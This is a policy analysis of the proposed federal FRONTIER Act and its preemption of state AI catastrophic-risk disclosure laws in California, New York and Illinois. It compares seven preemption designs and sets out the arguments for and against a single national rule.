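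The definition of "good enough" is unusual because the verifier would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it would seem to pass if its anticipated benefits came to $3 billion. But the people it could harm might not be the ones who benefit, and nobody can estimate such a small probability with much confidence.

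Besides uniform rules, developers would get some protection against federal restrictions on their models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No one in the federal government, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a model on that ground. Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market in June, so that protection may be worth more to a developer than relief from a few state filings.

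### What it would take away

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules is wider than the federal duties that would replace them. The federal duties would apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but states would lose the power to require catastrophic risk disclosures about any "AI model". New York's earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some smaller models distilled from larger ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop New York from bringing that rule back, even though no federal duty would cover those models.

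This gap could grow, because the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower the compute threshold because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power.

The bill could also leave a year in which neither publication duty applies. The ban on state rules has no delayed start date of its own, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose its publication duty that day, and the federal one might not begin until 1 March 2028. Most leading developers would presumably leave their existing frameworks online, but during that year nobody could penalise a developer under either law for breaking its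 framework's promises.

Congress can displace state laws in one sentence, but building evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors will take years, so state duties could end before federal ones begin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "sequencing" hazard. A bill could prevent it with a simple provision keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty has begun.

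The word "new" in the preemption clause could cause years of litigation. The clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the federal law. The sponsors clearly intended the clause to cover SB 53, but they stated that intention in a summary that Congress would not vote on. They could remove the doubt by naming the three state laws in the bill.

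Oddly, the clause also stops a state from requiring a document about catastrophic risk but seems to let it make developers pay for a catastrophe or forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. A state that lost a law like SB 53 might therefore try much more burdensome rules, and developers who want the bill for predictability may not get that predictability.

Licensed verifiers would get immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, under both state and federal law. Injured people could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Commerce could still revoke a careless verifier's licence, but if it didn't, state courts could not make up for that failure.

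Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving employees no way to report violations. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the bill's preemption clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their staff.

### One audit under seven designs

Suppose Congress copies California's publication and incident-reporting duties but leaves out audits, as legislators in California and New York both did. If Illinois still wants its audit, whether it can require one depends on how the federal law is designed.

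| Design | The Illinois audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Ends | No state can add a check that Congress left out |
| Floor | Continues | Another state could require a conflicting audit |
| One-for-one replacement | Continues, but needs a new subject | Disputes over which duties match |
| Ceiling that expires | Stops for a few years | Congress may extend it |
| Waiver for a lead state | Ends, unless the lead state adopts it | Federal officials may withdraw the waiver |
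| Federal rules that state attorneys general enforce | Ends if the rules are also a ceiling | States can enforce duties but not create them |
| One filing accepted by all | Continues | Saves paperwork but leaves conflicting rules in place |

Under a ceiling, Illinois would lose the audit even though Congress had put nothing in its place. Whether that is fair depends on why Congress left audits out, but a ceiling would have the same effect whether Congress had studied audits and decided they were a waste of money or had dropped them at the last minute to win a few votes.

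If Congress set only a minimum standard, Illinois could keep its audit requirement. A developer would publish one framework to satisfy both federal and Illinois law, then hire an auditor for Illinois. But if another state, such as Massachusetts, required a different audit by a different kind of auditor, the developer would need a second audit. Congress could reduce that risk without banning state audits by requiring states to accept any audit that met a federal standard.

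Under one-for-one replacement, federal law displaces a state duty only if it imposes a duty of the same kind. Illinois would lose its publication and incident-reporting rules but keep its audit. However, the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the state's publication and risk-management rules. If federal law displaced those rules, the auditor would still have a legal right to see the company's records but would have no state requirements to check them against. Illinois would need to amend its law so that the auditor checked companies against the federal framework, and Congress would need to allow that. Bullock calls one-for-one replacement "a very reasonable compromise", and it may be, but these changes would have to be drafted first.

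A temporary federal ceiling on state law is quite likely to become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. It also put an expiry date on its 1996 limits on state credit-reporting laws, and removed that date in 2003, weeks before the limits were due to lapse. Even a ceiling that expired on time would delay state rules. If the June draft's clause had taken effect in July 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement until July 2030, two and a half years after the planned start, and companies would have had three years to lobby for an extension.

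If Congress copied the waiver for car emissions and made California the lead state, Illinois would have to persuade legislators in Sacramento to adopt its audit requirement. A fairer version would let any state apply for a waiver. Either way, the audit requirement would depend on a federal official's approval, which has been unreliable for California's car standards since 2008.

State enforcement of federal rules is easy to combine with the other designs, and the FRONTIER Act includes it. A state attorney general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties, which would let states act when the federal government does nothing. But the state would normally have to notify the federal attorney general before suing, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case. If the federal government then resolved the matter with a weak settlement, the state might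 never get to continue, so states would have little protection against weak federal enforcement.

A single filing is the least ambitious design and probably the easiest to agree on. Congress could tell Commerce to create one form and a secure system for sending each report to every government entitled to it. The FRONTIER Act would already let Commerce set formats and send reports to the states. Illinois could then keep its 72-hour deadline and its audit requirement, and the developer would write each report once.

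### California's standing offer on incident reports

SB 53's clause on federal incident-reporting rules is a version of this last idea that does not need an act of Congress. The state may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is "substantially equivalent" to California's rules or stricter, and that is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard notifies the Office of Emergency Services. If the office later withdraws its approval, California's rules apply again.

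Because guidance documents qualify, CAISI could in principle publish a voluntary reporting standard, with technical detail written by federal staff, and California could penalize any developer that chose the standard and then failed to follow it.

The offer covers only incident reports, not frameworks or transparency reports. California might also stop receiving reports directly, since the federal standard need not require sending them to the state. New York avoids this by asking for a copy. The offer is also useful only while state law is in force, and the FRONTIER Act of July would leave California with no reporting rule for a federal standard to satisfy.

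In the example above, Illinois would not step aside voluntarily, because it accepts a federal substitute only if that requires audits.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule usually argue first for uniformity. Rep. Jay Obernolte says in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act will "provide developers with clear rules of the road". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, reports supporters' view that consistent standards help innovation.

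The evidence for this argument is currently weak because the three states' publication rules are almost the same. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had not advanced, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. A fourth or fifth state could still pass an incompatible law, especially after an accident, but no such law exists today.

National security is a better argument for replacing state law. In its March list, the White House treated AI development as an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy. Only the federal government can check a report of a stolen model against classified intelligence, warn an ally or talk to Beijing about an escaped agent. It can't do these things well if the reports go to California's emergency services office. A state legislature also has little reason to consider the burden its rules place on the rest of the country.

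National security is a strong reason for a federal duty to report incidents. It is a much weaker reason to abolish the state duty, since a developer can send the same report to two offices. The best counterargument is that sending it to a second office raises the risk of a leak. National security also doesn't explain why California should stop requiring companies to publish documents that foreign governments can already read.

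Some supporters mainly want Congress to act soon. Peters said "the window to get AI policy right is closing", and Subramanyam, who called the bill "not perfect", wanted one that could pass and get the president's signature. They see preemption as necessary to win Republican votes. They may be right, but Maloy, a Republican from Utah, has a plan that keeps state laws.

### The case for keeping state law

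Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium, and about 260 state legislators from all fifty states did the same in June. They argued that states had acted on known harms while Congress had not, and that the moratorium would remove the states' protections without replacing them.

That objection was decisive in 2025 because it was true, but it needs restating now that the federal plans have some content. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up present and future state laws "for nothing in return". She is right about the ceiling but wrong about getting nothing in return, at least for catastrophic risk, because the draft offered licensed auditors and federal power to set standards for frameworks.

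Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposes a fairer test. A national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", he said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The June draft failed this test because its preemption clause covered child safety and consumer protection, but its duties did not. The July bill comes much closer but still fails for developers below the federal thresholds.

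Maloy, who is from the other party, also makes the argument for state experiments. She says the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The strongest support for her view is the FRONTIER Act, which took its framework and transparency duties largely from California and has a compliance audit very similar to Illinois's. If Congress had passed a ceiling in 2025, it would have had no state laws to copy in 2026.

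No one has yet seen the results of the states' experiments, and Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028. This weakens the argument that states have already experimented enough for Congress to replace their laws.

### Preemption on conditions

Bullock accepts that federal law should eventually replace state law on catastrophic risk disclosure, but thought the June draft would do more harm than good. Bullock's main concern was that it would block the stronger laws states would probably pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI became more dangerous, rather than its effect on existing ones. Because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, the country might be left with a decent 2026 law "indefinitely".

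Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, draw on the history of other industries to reach a similar position. They think Congress should wait until state laws actually conflict. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants preemption to be narrow and conditional. It argues that government must at first check developers itself because there is not yet a market of independent assessors. According to Roll Call (2026), the group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The advertisements may have contributed to her change of position in November.

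The July bill resolves Bullock's complaint about breadth, but it worsens the problem Bullock saw with future laws because it has no expiry date. If a state discovered in 2029 that developers should also report a new kind of dangerous behaviour, it could not require them to, even if Commerce had shown no interest in doing so.

A member of Congress who holds the conditional view can put off legislating for years, and Bullock regards continued inaction as indefensible. After June's export controls, the likely alternative to a federal statute is more improvised decisions by officials who do not have to explain them. A floor avoids this problem better than waiting does, because Congress could create the federal office and its duties now and decide later whether the state laws had become a nuisance.

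### What evidence could settle, and what it could not

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much a patchwork of state laws costs. Developers could help settle this by publishing what they spend on each state's filings. The best evidence will come after January 2028, when companies have to pay for Illinois audits. The argument for uniformity will look weaker if those audits cost little and reveal a lot, and stronger if a second state demands an incompatible audit in the meantime.

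Whether Commerce can do the job is also partly a factual question. The FRONTIER Act would give it 180 days to write its main rules. Its record with the December 2025 order, which gave it 90 days to list burdensome state laws, is not encouraging. Some legislators would want to see the rules before giving up anything in exchange, and they could if the law delayed preemption until Commerce issued the rules.

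Better drafting could resolve the dispute over how far a preemption clause reaches. When a newspaper, a think tank and a lawyer disagree about whether a draft displaces the Illinois audit requirement, legislators can add a sentence stating whether it does.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the costs. A resident of Illinois may want more protection from a catastrophe than Congress thinks is justified, and no study can show whether Illinois should be allowed to insist on it. The FRONTIER Act weighs benefits against risks on the assumption that one federal standard can settle the question for everybody. Jacobs distrusts the companies and wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise". Obernolte says he worries that regulation could undermine American innovation.

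Trust matters most in predicting what Congress will do later. People who expect it to tighten a weak law after the first serious incident can accept a federal ceiling on state rules now, but those who have watched three privacy bills stall will not. The history of privacy legislation supports the second view, though the 99 to 1 vote shows that Congress can also change course quickly when states led by both parties object.
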